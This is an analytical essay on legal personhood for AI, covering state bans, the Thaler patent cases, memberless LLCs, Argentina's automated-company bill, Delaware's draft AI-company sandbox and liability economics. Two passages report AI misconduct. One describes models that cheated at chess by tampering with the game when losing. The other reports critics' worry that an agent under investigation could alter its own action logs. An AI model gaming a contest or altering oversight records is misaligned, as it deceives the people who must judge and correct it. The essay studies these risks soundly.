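Newer bills address what AI is as well as its legal status. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* would declare AI systems "non-sentient entities" for all purposes of state law. An AI could not marry, own property, or serve as an officer, director or manager of a company, and any such marriage or appointment would be void. Ohio's House Bill 469 contains similar provisions. Neither bill resembles the short definitions in North Dakota and Tennessee.

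The Missouri bill would also make the owner or user of an AI system responsible for harm it causes, and the developer could be liable for defects. Labelling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not excuse any of them from liability. If a parent company deliberately left an AI subsidiary without enough money to pay for damage, a court could make the parent pay.

Ohio's bill was still pending in August 2026. Missouri's Senate passed its version of the Act, but a House committee unanimously rejected it in May. The state's Chamber of Commerce and Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, had argued that the bill would stifle innovation and extend the government's reach. The sponsor, Senator Joe Nicola, told Parham he plans to file "something very similar" for the session that begins in January.

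### Why legislators want the bans

AI was a minor concern in the earliest debates. Nichols told an Idaho committee that the farming industry had brought her the issue because it feared legal personhood for livestock. She conceded that nobody was seeking nonhuman personhood in Idaho and called her bill "proactive". When colleagues asked for examples from elsewhere, she mentioned an orangutan and a planned Texas brothel whose robots were about to receive workers' rights. Liebman considers such stories apocryphal. James Patrick supported the bill on the Senate floor, saying, "I love my tractor, I love my car, but they don't count."

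Many sponsors have religious reasons. Nicola, who is also a pastor, told Parham that rights come from God and not from government. Ohio's Thaddeus Claggett cites the doctrine that only humans are made in God's image, and Tennessee's Mark Pody wants a line between machines and "God-created life". Kalantry interviewed or wrote to the Idaho and Utah sponsors and concluded that they define a person by human genetics. She notes that both states also have laws treating embryos as people. But both states kept an exception for companies, whose personhood a genetic test can't explain. Utah's sponsor, Walt Brooks, therefore misdescribed his bill when he told a committee that it identified personhood "as a human being, and that's it".

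The sponsors of Tennessee's law also appealed to child safety. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) refers to teenagers who killed themselves after forming attachments to chatbots that encouraged self-harm. These deaths are a serious reason to regulate chatbots, but the law does not affect how a chatbot may talk to a child, and a company could comply fully without changing its product.

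Accountability is a better reason to deny AI personhood. Representative Cody Maynard, whose bill passed the Oklahoma House by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, wants to stop companies from blaming accidents on their AI. In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight over who should*, the law professor Michael Froomkin agrees that personhood for programs would let their builders argue that they are not responsible. But he thinks it is a more pressing problem that in some states it is uncertain whether a chatbot is a product or a service, because the liability rules for the two are very different.

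A legislature can also directly stop defendants from shifting blame to an AI. California has barred defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI acted autonomously, Kalantry reports, and it did so without any declaration about personhood. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026) opposes personhood for AI and recommends treating it as a tool under ordinary product-liability law. That would protect an injured person better than a definition of "person" that leaves unclear whom to sue.

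### Whether the bans are premature

AI Frontiers' commentary argues that legislators are giving up options they may need. Some scholars think a limited legal status could help make advanced AI agents answerable for harm, though nobody yet knows whether they are right. The commentary accepts that today's language models probably should not be persons, but it argues for narrow prohibitions, such as bans on AI voting or on marriage between humans and AI. Bayern similarly told Parham that legislators should consider one right at a time, since the reasons for letting an AI make contracts have little to do with the reasons for letting it marry.

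In The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost, who runs the organisation The Harder Problem, objects mainly to the laws' permanence. None of them has an expiry date or requires a scientific review. He cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30% that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. Rost suggests a ban that would lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed it, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had materially changed.

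All four laws are ordinary statutes that a later legislature can repeal by the usual vote, so Rost overstates the problem when he writes that they close the question permanently. Utah's ban includes the Legislature itself, but a later act granting personhood would override it. Judges, however, can't repeal a statute. AI Frontiers' commentary identifies this constraint on judges as the laws' main effect, since AI systems had no legal rights to lose.

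Repeal still takes effort, and legislators may not bother. Rost compares the bans on AI personhood to a 1996 rule that stopped America's public health agency from using federal money to promote gun control. The rule did not forbid research on gun violence, yet funding for that research fell by 96% and stayed low for 24 years. The comparison is loose, as he partly admits, because those bans do not restrict research money. But it does show that officials may read more into a law than its text requires.

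The possibility of repeal is a good answer to the objection about legal personhood. Legislatures decide who has that status, and a mistaken refusal would be easier to correct than a mistaken grant, because an AI granted personhood might have property, contracts and creditors. The answer works less well for the declarations in Ohio and Missouri that AI is not sentient. Sentience is a matter of fact, so if the declaration is false, state officials would have to act on a falsehood until the law changed. The sponsors don't need this declaration to keep companies accountable, since a company can be liable for a sentient thing it owns, just as a person can be liable for a dangerous dog.

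### Whether the bans would stop an AI-run company

The AI-run company is a hard test for these laws because the AI needs no legal status of its own. Ordinary company law may be a greater obstacle to such a company. Robert Rhee's *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (2025) explains that American law requires the managers of corporations to be natural persons but allows other legal persons to manage firms that are not corporations. An AI is neither a natural person nor a legal person, so it cannot formally hold either post. It can still make the decisions if a human or a company holds the post and follows its advice.

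| State | What the text does | Effect on a company managed by an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho (law) | Forbids granting personhood to AI | None on the company's own status; no rule about who manages it |
| Utah (law) | Forbids courts, the Legislature and rule-making bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood | Much the same as in Idaho |
| North Dakota and Tennessee (laws) | Exclude AI from the word "person" | Could keep an AI out of posts open only to a "person"; does not stop a human manager from following an AI |
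| Ohio and Missouri (bills) | Would bar AI from company office | Would block a formal appointment, but not necessarily a human director who approves whatever the AI proposes |

Idaho's exception for entities recognised before July 2022 could cover only companies that existed by then, or any company of a kind that existed by then. The second reading is more plausible, since the first would put the legal status of every newer company in doubt. Liebman cites an article in which Linda Halsey argues that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the personhood of companies operated through AI.

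Tennessee's sponsors cited robot chief executives as a reason for their bill, but the resulting law doesn't address who may hold company office. Missouri's bill would come closer to preventing AI management in practice, because owners would have to "maintain oversight and control" of any AI that could affect people's welfare, property or safety. A director who approved all of an AI's decisions without reading them might therefore be negligent. But American courts usually let the state where a company is registered decide who may run it. If Delaware adopted its proposal for AI-run companies, Missouri could have trouble applying its ban on AI managers to a Delaware company that did business in Missouri.

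### The Thaler cases

People often cite the lawsuits of Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, as proof that courts have rejected AI personhood. Thaler applied for patents in many countries on a food container and a flashing emergency light, naming his AI system DABUS as the inventor. In 2022, a US federal appeals court ruled that an inventor must be an "individual", which in the Patent Act means a human being. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in 2023 and added that Thaler could not claim the patents merely because he owned the machine. An Australian judge had accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but an appeal court reversed that decision the next year.

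Thaler also tried to register the copyright in a picture that another of his systems had generated. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a work must have a human author in the first instance to qualify for copyright. Liebman summarises the ruling as meaning that AI cannot hold the copyright in what it creates, but Thaler had named the machine only as the author and claimed the copyright for himself.

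These courts were interpreting the words "inventor" and "author" in particular statutes. They did not decide whether an AI could own property, make a contract or be sued. Making his AI a legal person would not have won Thaler his patents, because the inventor had to be human. A company, for example, is a legal person and can own a patent, but it can't be an inventor. The courts also did not rule out protection for people who use AI in their work. The Washington court declined to consider Thaler's argument that he was the picture's real author, because he had not raised it properly before the Copyright Office.

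In 2021, South Africa did grant a patent that names DABUS as the inventor. Its patent office checks that an application is formally complete but does not examine whether the invention deserves a patent. The patent belongs to Thaler.

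## Companies run by AI agents

An AI system might make a company's decisions even if it cannot be a legal person itself. A law professor in Florida, the Argentine government and officials in Delaware have each worked out a way to leave many or all of those decisions to software, with the company as the legal person. The proposals differ in how many humans they keep and in what those humans would owe if the company caused harm.

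### Bayern's company without members

Shawn Bayern's construction relies on the limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business. Its owners, called members, adopt an operating agreement, a private contract that sets out how the company works and can replace most of the rules in the state's LLC statute.

The founder first files a short form with a state and becomes the company's only member. She then adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to carry out every lawful instruction from a particular program. Next she transfers money or other property to the company. Finally she resigns as a member and names no successor. The company remains registered and bound by the agreement to follow the program, but nobody has the right to change the agreement or bring in new owners. The company could also own the program that directs it.

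The main legal objection is that American LLC law assumes a company has members. Under the uniform act on which many states base their statutes, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern treats this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. A court might disagree, because the act defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, and it is odd for such an agreement to bind a company that has none. A judge could also reason that the 90 days exist to give heirs time to sort out a dead owner's business, and that legislators never meant to let a company continue indefinitely without an owner. No American court appears to have ruled on the question.

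In one variation, two LLCs run by software own each other, so each always has a member. This avoids the 90-day rule, though a judge could still consider the arrangement's purpose rather than its form. In either version, a company would also have to pay annual fees and keep a registered agent, the local representative who accepts legal papers. A state can dissolve a company that fails to do so.

The founder's resignation changes less in practice than in law. If she stayed on as a member but never checked on the program, it would have the same freedom from day to day. But she could still step in, sell the company or close it, which nobody inside the company can do once she has resigned.

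### The claim about Manfred

In 2026 a claim circulated that an AI agent called Manfred had already formed its own company. Manfred belongs to ClawBank, so ClawBank's account alone would not establish what happened.

A state register could confirm that the company exists, but probably not that an AI formed it, because an accepted form does not show whether a person or a program filled it in. In Delaware, the certificate that creates an ordinary LLC need not even name the members. The company's tax records would be more informative, because the Internal Revenue Service requires a company that applies for a tax number to name a human as its "responsible party". American banks also generally have to identify a human who controls a company before they open an account for it. If Manfred's company has a tax number or a bank account, a person is very likely behind it.

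Even if the whole story is true, Manfred is software that completed some paperwork, and the profits would belong to whoever owns the company.

### What Argentina's bill contains

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has promoted a plan for what he calls the "non-human corporation", which Harari publicly attacked. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) describes such a corporation as an entity run by AI agents or robots, with human shareholders optional. The bill is less radical. The government sent it to Congress on 29 May 2026, according to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the Argentine law firm Marval. El Cronista explained before the bill appeared that existing law requires a company to have persons behind it, either humans or legal persons that humans represent.

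The published draft of the *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026) has more than 270 articles, most of them about ordinary company business such as directors' duties and shareholder disputes. Article 14 introduces the *Sociedad Automatizada*, or automated company. A separate section creates the *Sociedad Descentralizada Autónoma Operativa*, which the draft abbreviates to DAO, after the English term "decentralised autonomous organisation".

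An automated company is a company of any ordinary type that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. It must declare this in its articles and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. Article 14 does not remove the company's owners or directors.

Article 1 of the draft still requires one or more persons to form a company and contribute to it, and Article 10 requires the company's articles to identify them. An owner can be another company, so there may be several companies between a company and its nearest human owner. The Next Web's statement that AI agents could own a company "with no shareholders at all" conflicts with these provisions, because the draft does not make an AI agent a person.

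The directors' position is less clear. Article 102 allows them to use AI to carry out operations or make decisions, but they remain liable and must configure and supervise the system. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* cites computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires who concluded that the bill would allow boards made up of AI agents. That is hard to reconcile with Article 102, which is written for directors who use AI and can be held liable. But Article 14 does not name a human who must answer for an automated company, so the researchers had some reason to worry.

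Even with human directors, an injured person might not recover all her losses. Suppose an automated company has 50 million pesos and causes 400 million pesos of damage through an error its directors could not reasonably have caught. Under Article 14, the company pays with its own assets. Limited liability protects its owners, and Article 101 makes directors liable only for fault, so the victims are left 350 million pesos short. They could claim the rest from the directors if the directors had ignored warnings, or from the owners if a court found that the owners had used the company to break the law. Article 14 itself requires neither insurance nor a minimum reserve.

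### The DAO and its humans

Under the bill, a DAO is a company whose organisation or governance depends essentially on technology, under a set of rules called a protocol. The protocol would often be a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out its terms automatically. The protocol need not involve AI, and could include a simple program that divides fees among the owners every Friday. A company that only kept its records on a blockchain would not qualify as a DAO.

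The draft requires at least one human legal representative, who is named on the public register and acts for the DAO wherever the law requires a human. It also requires a promoter, who signs the founding document and arranges the registration. The Next Web calls the promoter human, but the draft refers only to a "person", which could include a company. If anti-money-laundering rules require the DAO to register, one of its legal representatives must serve as compliance officer. The protocol must also ensure that only people or firms with verified identities can own a share.

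The promoter has unlimited liability, but only for the debts of setting up and registering the DAO. Once registered, the DAO takes over those debts and the promoter no longer owes them. The Next Web's phrase "a human on the hook for its debts" therefore overstates creditors' protection. Fossaceca's *Algocracia y DAO* sets out the narrower liability of the representative, who answers for deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of powers, and breaches of the law, the articles or instructions. If the protocol harms someone while the representative is doing the job properly, the victim can collect only from the DAO's own assets.

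State inspectors would also need a court order to examine any part of the protocol protected by intellectual-property or trade-secret law. This could make it hard to tell whether a loss came from a flaw in the code or from someone's decision.

### The Senate's demand for a responsible person

The bill made little progress until August 2026. Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*, reported on 11 August that the governing bloc had resumed the committee debate. Much of the later argument was unrelated to AI. El Día's *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* describes a hearing at which the lawyer Carlos Molina Sandoval praised the bill for making company disputes quicker and cheaper to resolve, while officials from La Pampa and La Rioja complained that it intruded on the provinces' powers.

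On 19 August the government reversed its position on automated companies. They would have to include a responsible person, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). Patricia Bullrich, leader of the governing bloc in the Senate, announced the change.

In September, C5N's *Distintas ONGs piden frenar las sociedades automatizadas* reported that the promised amendments had still not appeared. More than 30 organisations wrote to Bullrich that redrafting was no longer enough. They wanted the Senate to delete Article 14 and the DAO section and to amend Article 102. Minuto Uno's *No hay imputación sin personas* reports that Argentina's main industrial association also asked for both new forms of company to be removed. It quotes a judge and a prosecutor warning that the law cannot hold anyone responsible without an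 identifiable human. This objection is serious where the punishment is prison, but less convincing for ordinary debts and damages, because a victim can sue a company and the draft already keeps negligent directors liable.

The bill was still in the Senate in early October, and iProfesional cautioned that its content could change. A separate bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados, also covers automated companies and DAOs. Its title, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, includes the phrase "human responsibility".

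A requirement for a responsible person could mean someone who only receives lawsuits on the company's behalf, or someone who must supervise the AI and pay for negligence. Neither would help the victims in the earlier example, whose 350 million pesos were missing although nobody had been negligent. They would need someone to guarantee the company's debts, and few people would accept that job without insurance.

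### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware would give the AI agent a more formal role. The state is the legal home of more than two million companies, and their taxes and fees supply about a third of its revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware. In April 2026, the investor Mark Cuban posted on X that some state should let anyone form a company from an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital currency tied to the value of ordinary money. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the state's AI project.

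In June, a state committee published its proposal, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). The 36-page draft, dated 2 June, has no bill number and names no sponsor. Nobody had introduced it by the end of November. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's commentary of 30 November, says the bill awaits the legislature's return in January 2027. It would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass, because it would impose a tax and fees.

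The draft creates the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. Each AIC would have exactly one member, either a human or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. One AIC could not own another. For now, human ownership would be only theoretical, because AICs would exist inside a regulatory sandbox, a temporary trial in which officials relax some rules for selected firms. Only Delaware entities could apply to the sandbox, and individuals don't count as entities under its definition.

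The member picks an AI agent as manager, and the agent runs the business. The Ohio and Missouri bills would forbid this kind of appointment. If the company loses its AI manager, the member has 30 days to designate another and must run the business in the meantime. The member must also name a human representative, whose contact details go to the company's registered agent.

These rules would prevent Bayern's construction within an AIC. An AIC dissolves when it has no member, and the operating agreement cannot change that. Two AICs also cannot own each other, because the rules ban one AIC from owning another. But the draft lets an ordinary LLC be the member and does not say how that LLC must make its decisions.

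An AIC could run any lawful business except banking, and it couldn't use "bank" or "trust" in its name. Spotlight Delaware asked the principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run something as risky as a small nuclear power plant. He conceded that it could, but did not believe a company would. Applicants could also ask for exemptions from particular state rules, but the agency enforcing each rule would have to agree. Criminal and consumer-protection law would still apply.

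The draft also narrows the trial by letting an AIC in the sandbox test its service only with a "counterparty", which the definitions limit to entities. The AIC could sell freight planning to a shipping line, for example, but apparently not to a member of the public, though this restriction would not protect bystanders.

### The right to sue and the presumption of knowledge

Section 81-204 gives an AIC the capacity to sue and be sued in its own name. According to Spotlight Delaware, Zeberkiewicz said AI agents could file and defend lawsuits. Under section 81-702, however, only the member may start a lawsuit in the company's name to enforce its rights. The AI agent might notice an unpaid invoice and draft the claim, but the member would have to decide to bring it.

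The draft calls the AI agent a "person", but only "with respect to the manager". This wording lets the rules about managers apply to software without giving the agent rights it can use. The operating agreement binds the agent and can restrict whatever rights the manager might otherwise have, but only the company and the member may enforce it. The member can replace the agent, or change its structure and training, without the agent's consent.

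Section 81-103 deals with the difficulty of establishing a company's knowledge or intent when software makes its decisions. Liability for fraud, for example, usually depends on what someone knew or intended, so in an ordinary company a court considers the knowledge and intentions of its people. If no human at an AIC took part in a decision, the company could argue that nobody knew or intended anything.

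The draft blocks that argument with two presumptions. The AI agent and the company are presumed to know any fact the agent possesses, retains, or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. The agent is also presumed to have intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent human would have foreseen. If an AIC sells a crane and the agent's files contain a report of a cracked cable, the company could not easily claim it did not know about the crack.

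The presumption of knowledge may be too broad. A large language model can derive a vast number of facts from its training, many of which would never come up in a sale. A buyer could argue that the AIC "knew" of a design fault because an obscure engineering paper described it. The draft does not specify what evidence, if any, would rebut either presumption, and Fasken considers it uncertain how they would work in practice.

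### Who would pay for an AIC's harm

An AIC's member would have limited liability. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that this protection is the incentive to join the sandbox, and compared it to the protection any LLC provides. Section 81-303 attaches more conditions than his comparison suggests. The member can be liable if the AIC was not "adequately capitalized" at the time of the harmful act. Regardless of capitalization, the member is liable if it used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or allowed business that it knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose.

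To be adequately capitalised, a company must be able to keep trading and pay its debts on time, with enough capital for its type of business. It must also pass two numerical tests. If *A* is its total assets, *L* its liabilities, *C* its cash and near-cash, and *M* a minimum that the Secretary of State sets, then

*A* > *L* + *M* and *C* ≥ *M*.

The draft does not give a figure for *M*. Suppose it is $500,000, and the company that owns the imaginary container port forms an AIC to run the cranes. The AIC has assets of $2 million, including $600,000 in cash, and owes $1.2 million. It passes both tests, because its assets exceed its debts plus *M*, which total $1.7 million, and its cash exceeds the minimum. Then a crane drops a container on a lorry, and the driver wins $3 million in damages.

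The AIC now owes $4.2 million and has $2 million. The port company seems safe because the AIC had enough capital when the container fell. But section 81-402 requires the member to make further contributions "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and section 81-403 lets creditors enforce that duty. Restoring the AIC's capital to the required level would take more than $2.7 million, enough to pay the driver in full.

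On that reading, the member guarantees the company's debts, and the liability shield is worth little. Other provisions suggest the opposite. Section 81-303 protects the member from liability "by way of contribution or otherwise". The member can also dissolve the company, after which most creditors can claim from the member only what the member received in the winding-up. A court would have to decide which provisions prevail. The driver's compensation depends on the answer, so legislators would do better to settle the question before they vote.

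### Ending the trial

The sandbox would last 30 months, and each test would have to finish within 24. The Act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez has said she wants to move AICs from the sandbox into permanent law if the trial goes well, and that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". The draft sets an annual tax of $1,000 for each AIC, which gives the state a financial reason to judge the trial a success.

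An applicant must swear that it has the "technical and operational ability" to terminate its AI agent at the end of the test, or sooner if officials revoke its permission. It must also describe emergency measures that would promptly stop any unauthorised activity. The draft does not require anyone to test the shutdown before the company starts trading. A committee that includes the Attorney General and the state's Chief Justice would judge the plan from the application, normally within 30 days.

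The Secretary of State could suspend a test immediately and order the company dissolved on reasonable grounds, such as a suspected crime or activity outside the approved purpose. The owner could appeal to the committee but not to a court. The Court of Chancery, which handles Delaware's company disputes, could also dissolve an AIC at the request of a creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General.

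An order to dissolve a company does not by itself stop its software, so the duty to be able to terminate the agent matters. The state also needs to find out in time when something goes wrong. Fasken describes a sandbox in which the AI checks each planned activity against coded limits before acting and keeps a detailed log. The June draft requires the manager to document every action in a signed record but does not require the prior check. Fasken also summarises critics who doubt that officials could rely on such records, because the agent under investigation might be able to alter them.

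The table compares the three routes. The entries for Bayern's company assume that a court would accept it.

| | Bayern's memberless LLC | Argentina's bill, before the promised changes | Delaware's draft AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | Nobody, once the founder resigns | One or more people or companies; for a DAO, identified holders of its shares | One Delaware entity in the sandbox; the definition also allows a human, but never another AIC |
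| Who manages it? | A program, through the operating agreement | Directors, who may use AI; for a DAO, the protocol and a human representative | An AI agent that the member chooses |
| Who pays for harm? | The company, from its own assets | The company; directors or representatives if they are at fault | The company; the member in cases such as fraud or too little capital, and possibly through further contributions |
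| Who can shut it down? | A court or state officials, but nobody inside the company | The owners or a court; some technical failures also dissolve a DAO | The member, the Secretary of State or the Court of Chancery |
| Does the AI gain rights? | No, though it directs how the company uses its own | No | None that it can enforce |

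## The arguments for and against making AI a legal person

In Argentina's and Delaware's plans, the company is the legal person and the AI agent only manages it. When President Milei and Harari clashed in June 2026, they were arguing about companies that need no human decision-makers. Some scholars go further and want the AI itself to own property, make contracts and sue. Public argument about "AI personhood" often confuses these two proposals, but a reason to support the first is not always a reason to support the second. For example, a victim may be better off with a registered company to sue, but gains nothing if the software also owns its own computers.

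### A defendant with a name

Milei presented his plan on 3 June in a Financial Times article written with his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger. RealClearWorld's *Milei’s AI Gamble* (2026) gives the article's title as "Argentina Invites AI to Free Itself" and reports that he expected the new companies to matter as much as the Dutch East India Company of 1602. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Milei, the Tech Bros and AI Dreams* quotes him calling limited liability "a precondition for their existence". Harari replied in the Financial Times within days. Milei gave his fullest answer on 18 June in an official statement, Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026).

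Milei assumes that AI-run businesses are coming and that some of them will harm people. An injured person needs someone to sue and assets to claim. A legal person provides these because it has a name, an address for lawsuits and a net worth of its own. Milei therefore argues that Harari's warning supports legal personhood, because if AI-run companies are riskier than others, their victims have even more need of a legal person to sue.

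Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) make the same case for Delaware's AIC in their Fortune article, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. They write that a legal identity creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Steven Boykey Sidley, a columnist writing in Daily Maverick, worries about Milei's wish to leave AI unregulated but accepts this part of Milei's argument. He calls an unnamed agent that drains a bank account "a ghost" and describes personhood as "a leash".

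But with most AI agents, a victim can already sue someone, such as the business that deployed the agent. A new legal person helps the victim only if nobody can find that business or if the new person has money that the business lacks. Registration would also do little about Sidley's ghost, because thieves who use an agent to empty bank accounts will not register it.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez partly answer this by arguing that honest businesses would have a reason to register. An AIC's owner gets limited liability in return for accepting the draft's rules on capital, record-keeping and supervision. This could benefit the public, but the benefit comes from the rules, which a legislature could impose on any company that lets an AI agent spend its money.

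Harari feared that AI-run companies could come to govern countries much as the Dutch East India Company did after it burned the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and built a colonial capital in its place. Milei answered that the Dutch state had given the company an army and the power to make treaties, while a court can dissolve an ordinary company or seize its assets. He is right about the legal difference, but his answer assumes that the state will remain willing and able to use these powers against companies.

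### Harm that nobody answers for

In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) argues that AI will create more liability gaps, where existing rules hold nobody responsible for a harm. Courts often hold people liable because they intended a harm or carelessly failed to prevent it. But a system that learns may do something that its developer, owner and user neither intended nor could have foreseen. Brensing's examples include accidents involving self-driving cars and the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs contributed to a sudden fall in share prices. He reasons that if no human was at fault, the law needs something else to hold responsible, which could be the AI.

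The argument is weak because it assumes that no human can be liable if no human was at fault. Under strict liability, someone must pay for harm even if they were not at fault. In many countries, for example, manufacturers must pay when a defective product injures someone. Chesterman recommends building on such rules by making code traceable, imposing strict duties of oversight and requiring financial security for possible harm.

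Brensing objects that liability becomes a formality once the people who pay no longer make the decisions. Yet employers routinely pay for accidents that their drivers cause on routes the employers did not choose. His own design also weakens his case, because it puts each AI's company under a human-controlled holding company with ultimate liability. If the holding company must pay in the end, there is no gap in liability, whatever legal status the AI has.

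Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, describe a harder case. An AI agent earns enough money to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. There may be no owner to sue, and the agent's code may come from volunteers around the world.

Leibo and colleagues find a precedent in maritime law. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself. If the owner doesn't appear and pay, the court can sell the ship and give the money to the people with claims. They suggest that a court could similarly seize an ownerless AI agent's funds or "arrest" its software.

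This would close a gap, but it requires very little personhood. An arrested ship is still property and doesn't need the right to vote or start a business. A statute could similarly let courts freeze an ownerless agent's account and order hosting companies to disconnect it. Leibo and colleagues could accept this, since they count even a duty to submit to sanctions as "personhood". Claimants could still recover only what the account contained, and a ship is easier to detain than software that may be running in several countries.

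### What limited liability does to a gamble

Harari's main objection was that the usual punishments might not deter an AI. His article, which Internazionale published in Italian translation, describes an experiment by Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley. Models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek played against a powerful chess program and often cheated by tampering with the game when they were losing. Harari expects AI-run companies to exploit legal loopholes as readily. He argues that some may break the law outright, because the threat of prison deters human executives but not an AI.

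Milei replied that humans exploit loopholes too, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after the Enron fraud. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* quotes him as saying that imprisonment "is not the only way to deter unlawful conduct", since courts also punish companies financially. But a financial penalty can deter a company only to the extent that it has something to lose.

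Suppose a company has $1 million in capital and no debts. It can take a gamble that will either earn it $2 million or do $10 million of damage to other people. Let *p* be the probability of damage, and assume that a court always finds the company liable. Limited liability means that the owners can lose only their $1 million. Their expected gain, in millions of dollars, is

2(1 − *p*) − 1*p* = 2 − 3*p*.

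The expected gain for everyone, including the victims, is

2(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 2 − 12*p*.

The gamble is worthwhile overall only if the chance of damage is below one in six, but it is worthwhile for the owners at any chance below two in three. Between those figures, a company that maximises its owners' expected profit will take the gamble even though it does more harm than good on average. At an even chance of damage, the owners can expect to gain $500,000, while the victims can expect to lose $4.5 million that nobody repays.

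An owner's guarantee changes the choice, but only as far as the owner can pay:

| Who pays for the damage | Most they can lose | The gamble attracts them if the chance of damage is below | Their expected result at an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company alone | $1 million | 67% | Gain of $0.5 million |
| The company, and an owner with another $4 million | $5 million | 29% | Loss of $1.5 million |
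| The company, and an owner who can cover the rest | $10 million | 17% | Loss of $4 million |

Milei predicts that AI will lead to more and smaller companies, and he welcomes the competition. But small companies would make this problem worse. If the company had only $200,000 to lose, its owners would want to take the gamble unless the chance of damage was above 91%.

Compulsory insurance could also correct the company's choice if the premium reflected the risk. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, full cover would cost $10*p* million, where *p* is the chance of damage. At a 10% chance, the premium is $1 million, which the company can just afford, and the gamble still brings an expected profit of $800,000. At a 50% chance, the premium is $5 million, so the company cannot buy the cover and cannot lawfully go ahead. The requirement would also block some worthwhile gambles. At a 15% chance, the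 gamble is slightly worthwhile overall, but the company cannot afford the $1.5 million premium. The larger problem is that *p* is hard to measure for a new kind of business. If insurers charged every AI-run company the same premium, a company that had paid it would have no financial reason to refuse even the worst gambles.

All of this also applies to companies run by people. The economist Steven Shavell analysed it in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem", in which someone with too few assets to pay for the harm they cause has too little reason to avoid it. Human managers have other reasons for caution, including prison, their careers and their consciences. With a 50% chance of damage, an owner who ran the company herself would refuse the gamble if she would pay more than $1 million to avoid the personal punishment that followed. An AI manager has no such reasons unless its developers have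 successfully trained it to obey the law. However, human managers do not face prison for careless but lawful risks either. Harari has therefore identified a real loss of deterrence, but mostly where the harmful act is a crime.

Milei also accused Harari of contradicting himself. Harari had written that punishment would not restrain an AI, but also that bankruptcy would be like death to it. Milei argued that if bankruptcy were like death to an AI, AI managers should be more cautious than humans. But a fear of bankruptcy can make a manager more cautious or more reckless, depending on the company's finances. While the company is solvent, the fear is a reason not to gamble. If the company has $1 million and owes $2.5 million tomorrow, it will fail unless a gamble succeeds, so an AI that cared above all about the company's survival would gamble at any odds. Human directors of failing companies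 face the same temptation, and many countries make them personally liable if they trade on recklessly at their creditors' expense. Creditors could take nothing from an AI manager that had no property. The models Palisade tested cheated at chess when they were losing, which fits Harari's worry, though chess is weak evidence of how an AI would run a business.

### A shield for the firms behind the AI

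The experts who opposed Europe's "electronic persons" feared that people could use an AI's legal personhood to escape their own liability. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant shared this concern in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). In an essay for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from AI, Brakel compares an AI with this status to a foreign subsidiary (*Should AIs be people too?*, 2026). A firm could set up an AI entity, let it take risks the firm would not take itself, and let it fail if something went wrong.

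Advocates can answer that making an AI a legal person need not end anyone else's liability. A legislature could make an AI liable for its own wrongs and keep its developer liable too, which would give the victim two defendants. A legal person also need not have limited liability, as Britain's unlimited companies show. The objection is therefore much stronger against Milei's proposal, which treats limited liability as essential, than against personhood in general.

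The answer works less well for an AI that owns itself. Such an AI would have no owner to guarantee its debts, so the people it harmed would depend on its savings, its insurance or its developer's liability. Developers might reasonably resist paying for harm caused by a system they no longer had the legal right to correct or switch off.

### Trading instead of fighting

Salib and Goldstein make the most developed case for giving rights to the AI itself in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They argue that people would be safer if an AI could make contracts, own property and sue over injuries to itself or its property. They do not claim that AI deserves these rights.

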